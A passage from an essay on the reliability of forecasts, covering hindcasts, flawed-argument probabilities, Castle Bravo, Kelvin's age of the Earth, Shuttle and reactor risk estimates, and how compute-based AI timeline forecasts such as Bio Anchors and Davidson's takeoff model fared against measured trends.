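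Then companies learned to combine horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks dense shale to let oil flow out. *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026), from the US Energy Information Administration, puts output in 2025 at a record 13.7 million barrels a day, while the same logistic curve gives about 1.1 million. Oil is still finite, so the gap doesn't refute the theory. But Hubbert's total covered only oil that people could extract with the methods of his time, and fracturing added to it, much as the seismograph had added to the total in Illinois.

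### What hindcasts can settle

Each of these forecasters had a causal reason for their curve. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that people help each other survive, Hubbert knew that oil runs out, and Roodman started from growth theory. Hanson described a similar economic history with a series of exponential modes, none of which reaches infinity by itself. When someone sets a fitted curve against a causal argument, the curve usually rests on one too, even if unstated.

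This supports Yudkowsky's position less than it may seem to. The 1960 paper stated its mechanism openly, and the mechanism was plausible and fitted two thousand years of data. The paper's forecast for 2020 was still badly wrong, because another cause became more important.

Supporters of extrapolation can reply that forecasters can settle the choice with hindcasts rather than arguments. This works when there are many series to test, as Farmer and Lafond had with their dozens of technologies. *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?* (Keyfitz, 1982) describes a collection of 1,000 population forecasts, each compared with what happened later. Hubbert's method also has a record beyond its success with the American peak of 1970, and that wider record is poor. According to Oil & Gas Journal, forecasts of peak oil and gas for the world and for other regions have usually failed.

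World population and world output are each a single series, and hindcasts on them are weaker evidence than they seem. Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Elizabeth I could have used their equation to predict doomsday to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. But these hindcasts reuse the same early data, and von Foerster's group chose the equation after seeing the whole series. Yakovenko used newer estimates and a slightly different curve, and found that a fit to the data up to 1700 reaches infinity in the year 3130.

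A hindcast also can't include a break that hasn't happened yet. Fertility had not fallen worldwide before 1960, so a curve that ignored it did no worse in the test. Data from places where the break came earlier can partly make up for this, as European birth rates might have done. AI forecasters have fitted both exponential and faster-than-exponential curves to time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI systems can complete, but that record is much shorter and has no comparable record to check it against.

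## How far to trust a model of something never seen before

People can check a fitted curve against data that wasn't used to fit it. No outcome data exists for an event that has never happened, so they have to decide how far to trust a model of it before they can compare the model's prediction with what happens.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation doesn't give the probability of an event. It gives the probability of the event if the argument behind the calculation is sound. If $X$ is the event and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

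$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that a flaw would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The overall probability is

$$10^{-9}\times 0.999+10^{-3}\times 10^{-3}\approx 10^{-6}$$

The reader's estimate of about one in a million is a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, and 99.9% of it comes from the chance that the report is flawed. If a refined calculation lowered the report's figure to one in a trillion, the reader's estimate would still be about one in a million.

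Arguments probably fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

The weakest input is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. If the reader had put it at one in a million, the answer would have been two in a billion. The formula gives a good reason not to accept the report's number as it stands, but the number that replaces it is largely a guess.

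The same reasoning lowers very high probabilities. If a model gives an event a 99.9% probability, but there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong, and the event has a 20% chance of happening if it is, the overall probability is about 92%. A small chance of a flaw makes little difference to a forecast in the middle of the range.

### Safety arguments for particle colliders

Ord and colleagues considered claims that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of odds below $10^{-40}$ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Nobody is confident enough in a physics argument to justify a number that small.

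A safety analysis for an earlier collider in New York State put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, so even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody could have observed the Earth being destroyed.

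When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. The episode therefore supports both sides, because experts had missed a real flaw, but correcting it revealed no danger.

Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent arguments. In the example above, if a second independent argument also had a one in a thousand chance of failure, the chance of both failing would be one in a million, and the probability of catastrophe would be about two in a billion. In practice the gain is smaller, because two arguments about the same collider usually share some physics.

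### Igniting the atmosphere and Castle Bravo

During the Second World War, physicists working on the atomic bomb considered whether it might set fire to the air. An explosion could heat nitrogen enough to make its nuclei react, and the energy from those reactions might heat the next region of air. Three of the project's scientists summarised the calculations in a 1946 report, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

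The Los Alamos National Laboratory report compares how fast the reactions would produce energy with how fast the air would lose it. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it away, and most of the radiation escapes because air is so transparent. The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature the scientists considered.

Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the scientists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming a reaction almost every time two nuclei met with enough energy. On these assumptions, energy losses were less than three times the gains at around 100 billion degrees. But heating enough air to that temperature would have taken over a thousand tonnes of fully consumed bomb material. The scientists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a runaway reaction, but asked for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental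 basis.

They were right about the atmosphere, and later bombs were far larger. The largest American one, Castle Bravo, exploded in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954 with a yield of 15 megatons. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the predicted yield as five to six megatons, while Ord and colleagues give it as four to eight.

Most of the lithium in Bravo's fuel was lithium-7, which the designers expected to do almost nothing. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, fast neutrons from the explosion split lithium-7 into helium and tritium, and tritium is an excellent fusion fuel. The designers understood the relevant nuclear physics but left an important reaction out of their model.

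The forecasters had predicted the yield of an earlier test, which used a different fuel, much more accurately. *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), reports that the 1952 Ivy Mike test was expected to yield 10 megatons and yielded 10.4. This success gave little assurance about Bravo, because Mike's fuel did not contain enough lithium-7 to reveal that the forecasters had left out its contribution to the yield.

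For safety planning, Bravo's designers had also calculated an upper limit on its yield that allowed for 15 megatons. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, planned aircraft distances for an even larger explosion, which may have saved lives. The limit held for the same reason the calculation about the atmosphere did. A forecaster who only needs to know that something stays below a limit can make every uncertain assumption err in the same direction, but this doesn't help predict the most likely value.

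Even so, fallout from Bravo overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islands would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield, since a seven-megaton test in the same series produced a cloud of similar size. A better yield estimate would therefore not have been enough to keep the islanders safe. Planners had left them in place partly because they relied too heavily on one earlier test, Mike, which had produced surprisingly little local fallout.

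### Kelvin's age of the Earth

In the nineteenth century, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated the Earth's age from the rate at which rock gets hotter with depth. He assumed that the Earth had solidified at a uniform high temperature and then lost heat only by conduction through solid rock. As the outer layer cools and thickens, the temperature rises less steeply with depth. For an Earth that starts $\Delta T$ degrees hotter than its surface, the gradient $G$ after time $t$ is

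$$G=\frac{\Delta T}{\sqrt{\pi\kappa t}}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad t=\frac{\Delta T^2}{\pi\kappa G^2}$$

where $\kappa$ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. Kelvin took $\Delta T$ as about 3,900°C, $G$ as 0.036°C per metre and $\kappa$ as about 37 square metres a year, which gives an age of about 100 million years. He allowed a range of 24 to 400 million years for uncertainty in the measurements. The Earth is actually about 4.5 billion years old.

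Kelvin used good numbers to calculate the Earth's age. In American Scientist (2007), the geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter write that modern values in the same calculation still give only 24 to 96 million years. His error was in the mechanism he assumed, so better measurements couldn't have fixed it.

England and his co-authors show that adding the Earth's internal radioactive heat to Kelvin's model would hardly have changed the answer, although many accounts, including that of Ord and colleagues, blame his ignorance of radioactivity. In 100 million years, conduction can draw heat from only about the outer 100 kilometres, so radioactive heat produced deeper down would not have reached the surface.

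Kelvin's former assistant John Perry found the more damaging error in 1894 and published his objection the next year. If the interior can flow, even very slowly, it carries heat up to the base of the crust and keeps the gradient steep for much longer. With a solid lid 50 kilometres thick over a well-mixed interior, the measured gradients fit any age up to two or three billion years. Kelvin had considered a fluid interior decades earlier, in a passage attacking the geologists' view that the crust had stayed much the same. He denied that any such hypothesis with "the smallest vestige of probability" could rescue that view.

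Kelvin also calculated that the Sun could not have shone for more than about 100 million years on energy from its own gravitational contraction. This fitted his age for the Earth and probably made him more confident, but the Sun runs on nuclear fusion. His two fairly separate arguments agreed because each left out a different process. Ord and colleagues' advice to seek independent arguments is still sensible, but two incomplete models can agree by coincidence.

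Geologists who declined to calculate the Earth's age did no better than Kelvin. One of them, Andrew Ramsay, told Kelvin in 1867 that he could suggest no limit to the length of geological history. Kelvin's challenge helped persuade geologists that the Earth had a finite age they could try to estimate.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two Shuttles and their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. After the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100.

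Feynman also reported that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 24. Many of these were early flights of new designs, and he thought special care might bring the failure rate for a mature rocket just below 1 in 100. The Shuttle used two such rockets, which doubles the risk.

The table compares these figures with several formal risk assessments. The results attributed to Wiggins, Weatherwax and NASA's 1998 assessment come from Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. The result of the study done just after Challenger comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

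| Source of the estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Losses expected in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Wiggins | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| NASA's 1998 assessment | 1 in 234 | 0.6 |
| Engineers | About 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Study just after Challenger | 1 in 78 | 1.7 |
| Past rockets, with Feynman's allowance for care | 1 in 50 | 2.7 |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 3.9 |
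| Past rockets, unadjusted | 1 in 12 | 11 |

Two losses are enough to reject the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, under which the chance of two or more would be about one in a million, but not enough to choose between the engineers' figure and Weatherwax's. At the engineers' 1 in 100, there would be a 39% chance of at least two losses, and at Weatherwax's 1 in 35, a 26% chance of no more than two.

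The managers' failure is weak evidence about modelling, because they don't seem to have got their figure from a model. NASA officials had argued that the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because the Shuttle carried people.

The overall loss rate also averages over a large change in risk. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used NASA's latest risk model, which incorporated the lessons of 30 years of flights, to estimate the risk of earlier flights. The risk barely improved over the first 25 flights, then fell in steps, mainly after the accidents. Benjamin and colleagues give Hamlin's figure for the first flight as 1 in 12. The spaceflight news site collectSPACE reported slightly higher risks from the same NASA review: 1 in 9 for the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for the next 16. At those rates, the expected number of losses in the first 25 flights was 2.6. NASA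 lost one shuttle, and the chance of losing one or none was about 25%.

If this reanalysis is right, even the engineers underestimated the risk of the flights they were working on by a factor of about ten. The unadjusted record of past rockets matches the estimate for the first flight. The exact match is a coincidence, because the record covers only the boosters and the estimate covers every cause of loss. But Feynman's adjustment removed the failures of new designs, even though the Shuttle was itself a new design.

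The formal assessments used probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list sequences of failures that could cause an accident, estimate the probability of each sequence from the parts involved, and add up the probabilities. The total omits the risk from any sequence missing from the list. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed assessment just before the Challenger flight would have put the risk about five times too low.

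### Nuclear reactors

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first full risk assessment of this kind for nuclear power. It put the chance of a core meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Benjamin and colleagues compare this with three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, which is 1 in 5,000, or four times the predicted rate.

Three accidents is a small sample. If the study's figure were right for all reactors, the expected number of accidents would be 0.75, and the chance of three or more would be about 4%. The count also depends on what qualifies as an event. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives five, or 1 in 3,000. The study was also about American reactors, and only one of the accidents, Three Mile Island, happened in the United States.

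Benjamin and colleagues also point out that the first two accidents came within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the prediction. This comparison is biased toward a high rate because the period it covers ends just after an accident.

Only Fukushima has been classed as an accident of a kind the study had properly considered. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments misled the operators, and at Chernobyl the operators took harmful actions that analysts at the time did not model. One such accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the study's prediction, though a single event is weak support. The larger problem seems to be that the analysts left out kinds of accident that later happened.

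### Testing the parts

Modellers can reply that they can test the parts of a mechanism before anyone builds the whole. Fermi's team did this with small piles, and Hanson's rule to "test near, apply far" is similar. Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass, by contrast, went wrong because nobody had measured one of its inputs.

Feynman thought engineers should develop engines the way they normally do, testing materials first, then larger parts such as bearings, and finally the complete engine, so they find most faults while those are still cheap to fix. NASA instead designed the Shuttle's main engine all at once, and its engineers struggled to trace the causes of cracks and other faults. Yet the main engines never destroyed a Shuttle. A leaking booster seal led to the loss of Challenger, and a piece of foam that hit the wing led to the loss of Columbia.

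Both accidents involved interactions between parts. Hot gas escaping past the seal damaged the fuel tank, and foam from the tank struck the wing. Benjamin and colleagues write that tests of separate subsystems tend to miss such interactions. Tests of the complete vehicle could reveal them, but engineers would need about 3,000 successful flights in a row to be 95% confident that the risk of failure on each flight was below 1 in 1,000.

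Engineers had noticed hot gas eroding the seals on earlier flights. Officials were reassured because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. They also had a mathematical model of the erosion, but part of it was a curve fitted to scattered data, with some points at twice or half the predicted value. Feynman wrote that the worst mistake was believing the model's answer.

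Physicists could test some parts of the calculation of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They had measured how neutrons react with nitrogen, and even the highest values were far below the rate they assumed for reactions between two nitrogen nuclei. They had not measured that second reaction directly, which is why the exaggerated assumption mattered. For Bravo, a laboratory could in principle have measured what fast neutrons do to lithium-7, but the model treated lithium-7 as inert, so its users had little reason to test it.

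Kelvin did test part of his model. Perry had also suggested that rock might conduct heat better when hot. Kelvin replied in *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth* that there was no ground for this, and the 1895 article *On the Age of the World* reports that his experiments showed Perry's suggestion was almost certainly wrong. These experiments did not test whether the Earth's interior could flow. The same article says that Kelvin now favoured an age of about 24 million years, which was even further from the truth.

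Kelvin also had evidence from tides that much of the Earth's interior was as rigid as steel. It is rigid over the hours of a tide, but it flows over millions of years. To test that part of his model properly, he would have needed observations over a much longer time.

Reactor analysts could collect failure records for equipment such as pumps and valves, but had much less evidence about how operators would behave in an emergency. For colliders, cosmic rays have already produced something close to the whole experiment in nature. This is better evidence than tests of individual parts, provided the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones closely enough.

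Engineers can partly correct for what a model omits by checking how wrong earlier models were. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, note that new rockets have failed much more often in their early flights than risk assessments predicted, so they estimate the risk from past launches instead. Benjamin and colleagues keep the risk assessment but add a margin for what it may have missed. The margin is about as large as the calculated risk for a cautious design based on familiar technology, about four times as large for new technology developed under pressure, and up to nine times as large in extreme cases.

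For the Shuttle, this approach treats past risk models as a reference class and uses their errors to correct a new one. It depends on having earlier models of similar machines. Frisch and Peierls had no earlier bomb forecasts to learn from. Bio Anchors, a model for forecasting human-level AI, faced the same difficulty, and its estimate of an important parameter was wrong.

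## Forecasting human-level AI from computing power

Bio Anchors belongs to a family of forecasts in which the forecaster assumes that human-level AI needs a certain amount of computing power, then extends a trend to estimate when that much will be available. The assumption is a small structural model and the rest is trend extrapolation, so the method can fail if the assumption is wrong or if the trend changes.

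The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated how much calculation the retina does, because scientists understood it better than the rest of the brain. From this he estimated that the whole brain performs about $10^{13}$ operations per second. Based on a graph of past computing power, he expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive around the same time.

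Supercomputers reached Moravec's figure for the brain, $10^{13}$ operations per second, on schedule. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) gives the year as 2008, and Japan's Earth Simulator had already passed that speed in 2002. Human-level AI did not follow, and the forecast would have failed even with a generous margin for error. In 2022, Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten, mentioned a Japanese supercomputer that could do $10^{17}$ operations per second, ten thousand times Moravec's figure, but nobody knew how to get human-level AI out of that machine either.

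### Three quantities and one trend line

Yudkowsky's essay is a series of imaginary conversations, in one of which he tells Moravec what went wrong. He argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power that knowledge makes necessary. In symbols, human-level AI becomes possible at the first time $t$ when

$$C(t)\ge R(K(t))$$

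Here $C$ is the available computing power, $K$ is knowledge, and $R(K)$ is the computing power that someone with that knowledge would need, which falls as $K$ grows. Moravec had a good trend line for $C$, but nobody could plot $K$ or $R$. He set $R$ equal to the brain's speed, and so assumed that engineers would know how to use the hardware about as well as evolved brains use theirs.

Yudkowsky had been too optimistic himself. His essay quotes a forecast he made in 1999, at age 19, that an AI able to improve itself beyond human level would most realistically arrive in 2020.

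Yudkowsky also objects to using the brain as a yardstick at all. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks comparing computation is no better, because an AI's use of computation will differ from a brain's as much as its use of energy does.

This is a fair criticism of Moravec, who was writing when nobody had a method that kept improving with more computation. As late as 2007, the winning entry in Netflix's contest to predict film ratings combined 107 models, because researchers had no standard way to turn more computation into better results. The criticism is weaker against later forecasts, because modern neural networks improve fairly predictably when trained with more computation. Later forecasters therefore have evidence for the link between computation and ability, which Moravec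 could only assume.

Yudkowsky argues that even in 1988 it was reasonable to predict that someone would eventually build human-level AI, because brains show that it is possible and researchers kept making progress. The date is much harder to predict. People foresaw nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, but not that they would come in 1945 and 1903. In both cases, he writes, some people thought the invention was fifty years away when it was two years away. He advises planning for no more than about two years' warning of human-level AI.

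Szilard's experience with the chain reaction fits this pattern. But predictions that something will happen "eventually" have a better record partly because they have no deadline, which makes them hard to prove wrong.

### How Bio Anchors works

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the missing quantities. She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" AI model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Unlike Moravec, she estimated the computation needed to train such a system as well as to run it. She measured computation in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation.

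Cotra started from an estimate that the brain does about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, give or take a factor of a hundred. She assumed an AI would be somewhat less efficient and need $10^{16}$. A neural network running at that speed would have roughly $10^{15}$ parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, had about $10^{11}$.

The computing power needed to train such a network depends on how quickly it gets useful feedback. Cotra called this the horizon, meaning how much experience a model needs before it is clear whether a small change has made it better or worse. The horizon is about a second for playing a slot machine and might be ten years for starting a company. Nobody knew the right horizon for transformative AI, so she used three ranges. She added three estimates based on a human childhood, the human genome and the whole of evolution.

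The table gives her median for each, assuming the algorithms of 2020, as summarised by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

| Estimate | Assumption | Training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About what a brain does by age 32, adjusted upwards | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% or 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
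| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | $3\times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 15% or 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

Epoch AI gives the long horizon 20% and the short horizon 15%, while Alexander gives the reverse. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are much too low.

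Some of these estimates are very rough. Alexander explains that Cotra calculated the one for evolution by multiplying about $10^{16}$ seconds by $10^{20}$ animals alive at any moment and by $10^5$ FLOP per second for each animal, as if every animal were a tiny worm.

Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford each amount. She assumed that the computation needed would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved, and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would reach \$1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP.

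The medium-horizon estimate shows how the pieces fit together. In 2020 a dollar bought about $10^{17}$ FLOP. By 2025 the price would have halved twice, and better algorithms would have halved the requirement twice if each halving took 2.5 years. A budget of \$1 billion would then buy effective compute, which counts gains in algorithms as extra computation, of

$$10^9\times 10^{17}\times 4\times 4=1.6\times 10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}$$

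The requirement is about 19 million times larger, or 24.2 doublings. After 2025, falling prices add 0.4 doublings a year, spending adds 0.5 and algorithms add 0.4, for a total of 1.3. Closing the gap therefore takes

$$\frac{24.2}{1.3}\approx 19\text{ years}$$

That gives a date of about 2044, or slightly later once spending reaches its limit. The long-horizon and evolution estimates give later dates. With everything combined, Cotra's model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

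### Objections in 2021

Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake more carefully. He noted that her median was 30 years away, which is where every prediction puts human-level AI, according to an old joke among forecasters. This match is a reason to suspect her forecast, but it doesn't show where the error is.

Yudkowsky also objected to the rate of algorithmic progress that Cotra used. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, then the methods of 2006 were only about 50 times less efficient than those of 2021. Someone using 2006 methods should therefore have been able to match the best AI of 2021 with 50 times as much computation. Yudkowsky found this absurd, since researchers in 2006 were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. His argument suggested that Cotra's rate was too slow, though it didn't establish the true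 rate.

He expected researchers to find cheaper ways to reach human-level AI than training one enormous network, and thought three decades was long enough for methods to change a lot. He was reluctant to name a year, but admitted that he acted like someone whose median estimate was "well before 2050".

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy agreed with many of the criticisms but still found the method useful. In his Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he treats training a giant model as a brute-force route that should eventually work, so the date when it becomes affordable is a rough latest date for human-level AI. Yudkowsky, replying to a similar argument, said that the route might not work at any price. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not very far beyond GPT-3.

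### Davidson's revision

In Bio Anchors, AI doesn't speed up AI research. Tom Davidson added this effect in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). His target was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. His median estimate for training it was about $10^{36}$ FLOP with the algorithms of the early 2020s.

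Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up current methods, which is the assumption Yudkowsky rejected.

As effective compute grows, AI systems can do a larger share of all work, including research on algorithms and chips. This speeds up that research, and the prospect of profit attracts more investment. Davidson's central estimate was that effective compute must grow by four orders of magnitude between AI that can do 20% of economic tasks and AI that can do all of them. At a steady 3.6-fold a year, this would take about seven years. According to a 2023 review on Astral Codex Ten, the faster research and added investment shorten this to about three years.

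The revision moved the median from 2053 to 2043. But the feedback matters most near the end, when AI can already do much of the research, so it can't explain why progress in the early 2020s was faster than Cotra expected.

### Scoring the inputs

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with newer measurements from Epoch AI. In February 2026 Alexander used the comparison to score Cotra's forecast as well, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* The table shows annual growth, with the assumed rate for physical computation calculated from the other two.

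| | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation in the largest training runs | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra and Davidson came close in their forecasts of spending and the price of computation. They didn't account for developers making training runs longer, but most of their error came from their forecasts of algorithmic progress.

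GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ FLOP to train, so a system needing $10^{35}$ is twelve orders of magnitude away. If effective compute grows $g$-fold each year, the time needed is $12/\log_{10}g$ years:

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10}3.6}\approx 22\text{ years}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{12}{\log_{10}10.7}\approx 12\text{ years}$$

Counting from 2020, correcting both rates moves the date from 2042 to 2032. Correcting only the rate for algorithms moves it to 2033, and correcting only the rate for physical computation moves it to 2038.

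The assumed rate of 3.6 is probably too high for most of the period. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate twelve orders of magnitude take 31 years. Crox also gives 2.5-fold as the original rate in Davidson's model, compared with a measured rate of about 12-fold. On those figures, the forecasters' error was even larger.

Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six leading systems dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 contest. The best system of 2019 needed 44 times less than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months.

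This works out at 1.7-fold a year, well below the measured 3.0. Cotra chose an even slower rate, reasoning that researchers can work directly on a simple benchmark but can't directly reduce the computing power needed for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Her adjustment accounts for about a third of the error, and the study's rate accounts for the rest.

Alexander's explanation is that the speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task by 2019, so researchers had already found most of the savings. More savings remained at the frontier, where systems attempt things for the first time. Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". The measured rate of progress is also uncertain because it is hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that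 of better training data.

Alexander writes that Crox's recalculation with Epoch AI's figures moves the date in Davidson's model to 2030, but Crox changed more than the growth rates. Faster growth alone moved the date from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also judged that AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, this lowers the computation needed for full automation from $10^{36}$ FLOP to about $2\times 10^{32}$ FLOP. Both changes together gave late 2028, and the average of a central, a fast and a slow scenario was about 2030.

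Roughly half of the ten-year shift therefore comes from a new estimate of the threshold. Crox thought the share of research tasks could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, so the new estimate is also a judgement, though it uses evidence about actual AI systems that wasn't available to Cotra.

### How much this vindicates

Alexander thinks Cotra got most of the difficult things right. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation, and better algorithms have acted much like additional computation. He counts only two clear breaks in the relevant trends. The size of training runs began to grow faster around 2010, which Cotra already knew. The length of tasks that AI models could complete began to grow faster around 2024, after developers taught the models to do more computation while answering. Cotra's forecasting model didn't use that measure.

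The strange range of biological estimates also distorted the forecast less than critics expected. The highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel, and Alexander writes that the result barely changes if you keep only the most plausible one, which assumes a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. He couldn't tell whether this was due to good design or luck.

The choice of estimate matters less when growth is faster, just as it matters less for transistors than for solar panels. The short-horizon and long-horizon estimates differ by five orders of magnitude, a gap that takes 13 years to cross at 2.5-fold growth a year but only five years at 10.7-fold.

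A sensitivity test that Alexander ran in 2022 had made the forecast look robust. He changed the weights to suit his own views, cut the limit on spending to a tenth, and assumed that the economy would grow more slowly and computation would get cheaper more slowly. He also assumed that algorithms would improve faster, halving the computation required every 18 months. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But some of these changes offset each other, and even his faster rate for algorithms was only 1.6-fold a year, so the test didn't show the effect of a higher rate.

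The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on only one or two inputs. He thought Moore's law was the important one, but he also pointed out that the model's rate of algorithmic progress was based on little evidence. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, writing with two more years of data, correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than the model assumed. He also objected that Cotra had made the model overconfident by using single values instead of ranges for important growth rates.

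Yudkowsky's expectation of an earlier date has held up better than Cotra's median, judging by forecasts made since. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. In February 2026, Alexander put the range of current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates mostly from people who expected present methods to fail. It isn't yet known who was right, because these are all opinions about a future date.

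Yudkowsky's main reason, that a change of method would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, has held up less well. Alexander sees no change of that size, and scaled-up networks kept improving far beyond GPT-3.

Yudkowsky had allowed for this outcome. If human-level AI came as early as 2025, he wrote, developers might well build it with familiar methods, in which case Cotra's forecast must have gone wrong somewhere else. He also wrote that even a modest advance within deep learning would upset her calculation if it cut the computing power required by more than half in two years. Algorithms that improve threefold a year halve that requirement in under eight months. He was therefore right about which input was weak, but because his argument predicted an early date with or without a new method, the early date is little evidence for his account of how AI would develop.

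Nobody has yet built the AI that Cotra and Davidson were forecasting, so Crox and Alexander could score only the growth of the inputs, not the estimates of how much computing power that AI requires. If transformative AI needs $10^{41}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, as in the evolution estimate, then even training runs growing 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3 would not reach that threshold until about 2037, though they would reach $10^{32}$ FLOP in 2029. Measurements of computing power alone can't show which threshold is closer to the truth.

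## Forecasting AI from measured progress, 2021 to 2026

A forecaster can plot how well AI systems perform over time and extend the curve, instead of guessing how much computing power human-level AI needs. This works only if their abilities improve fairly smoothly. In late 2021 Yudkowsky argued about whether they would with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI.

Christiano expected important technologies to arrive first in weaker but still useful versions, because if many people are trying to build something valuable, someone will probably build a mediocre version before anyone builds a superb one. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expected a threshold near human level, which *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes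 as a phase transition. In his view, trends in weaker systems wouldn't show where that threshold was, just as the raw neutron counts in Fermi's pile didn't show where it would become critical.

Computer chess is probably the historical example that best supports Christiano's view. Programs gained strength fairly steadily for decades, and in 1990 Kurzweil extrapolated their progress to predict that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The forecast worked partly because chess players have ratings, so the threshold was known.

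Yudkowsky's best example is the human brain, which is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and made of similar parts. Someone who had plotted the brain sizes of apes over millions of years would have had no reason to expect spacecraft. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting apes for their ability to do science, so a small change could produce a large gain in that ability. AI developers, by contrast, work directly on making their systems useful.

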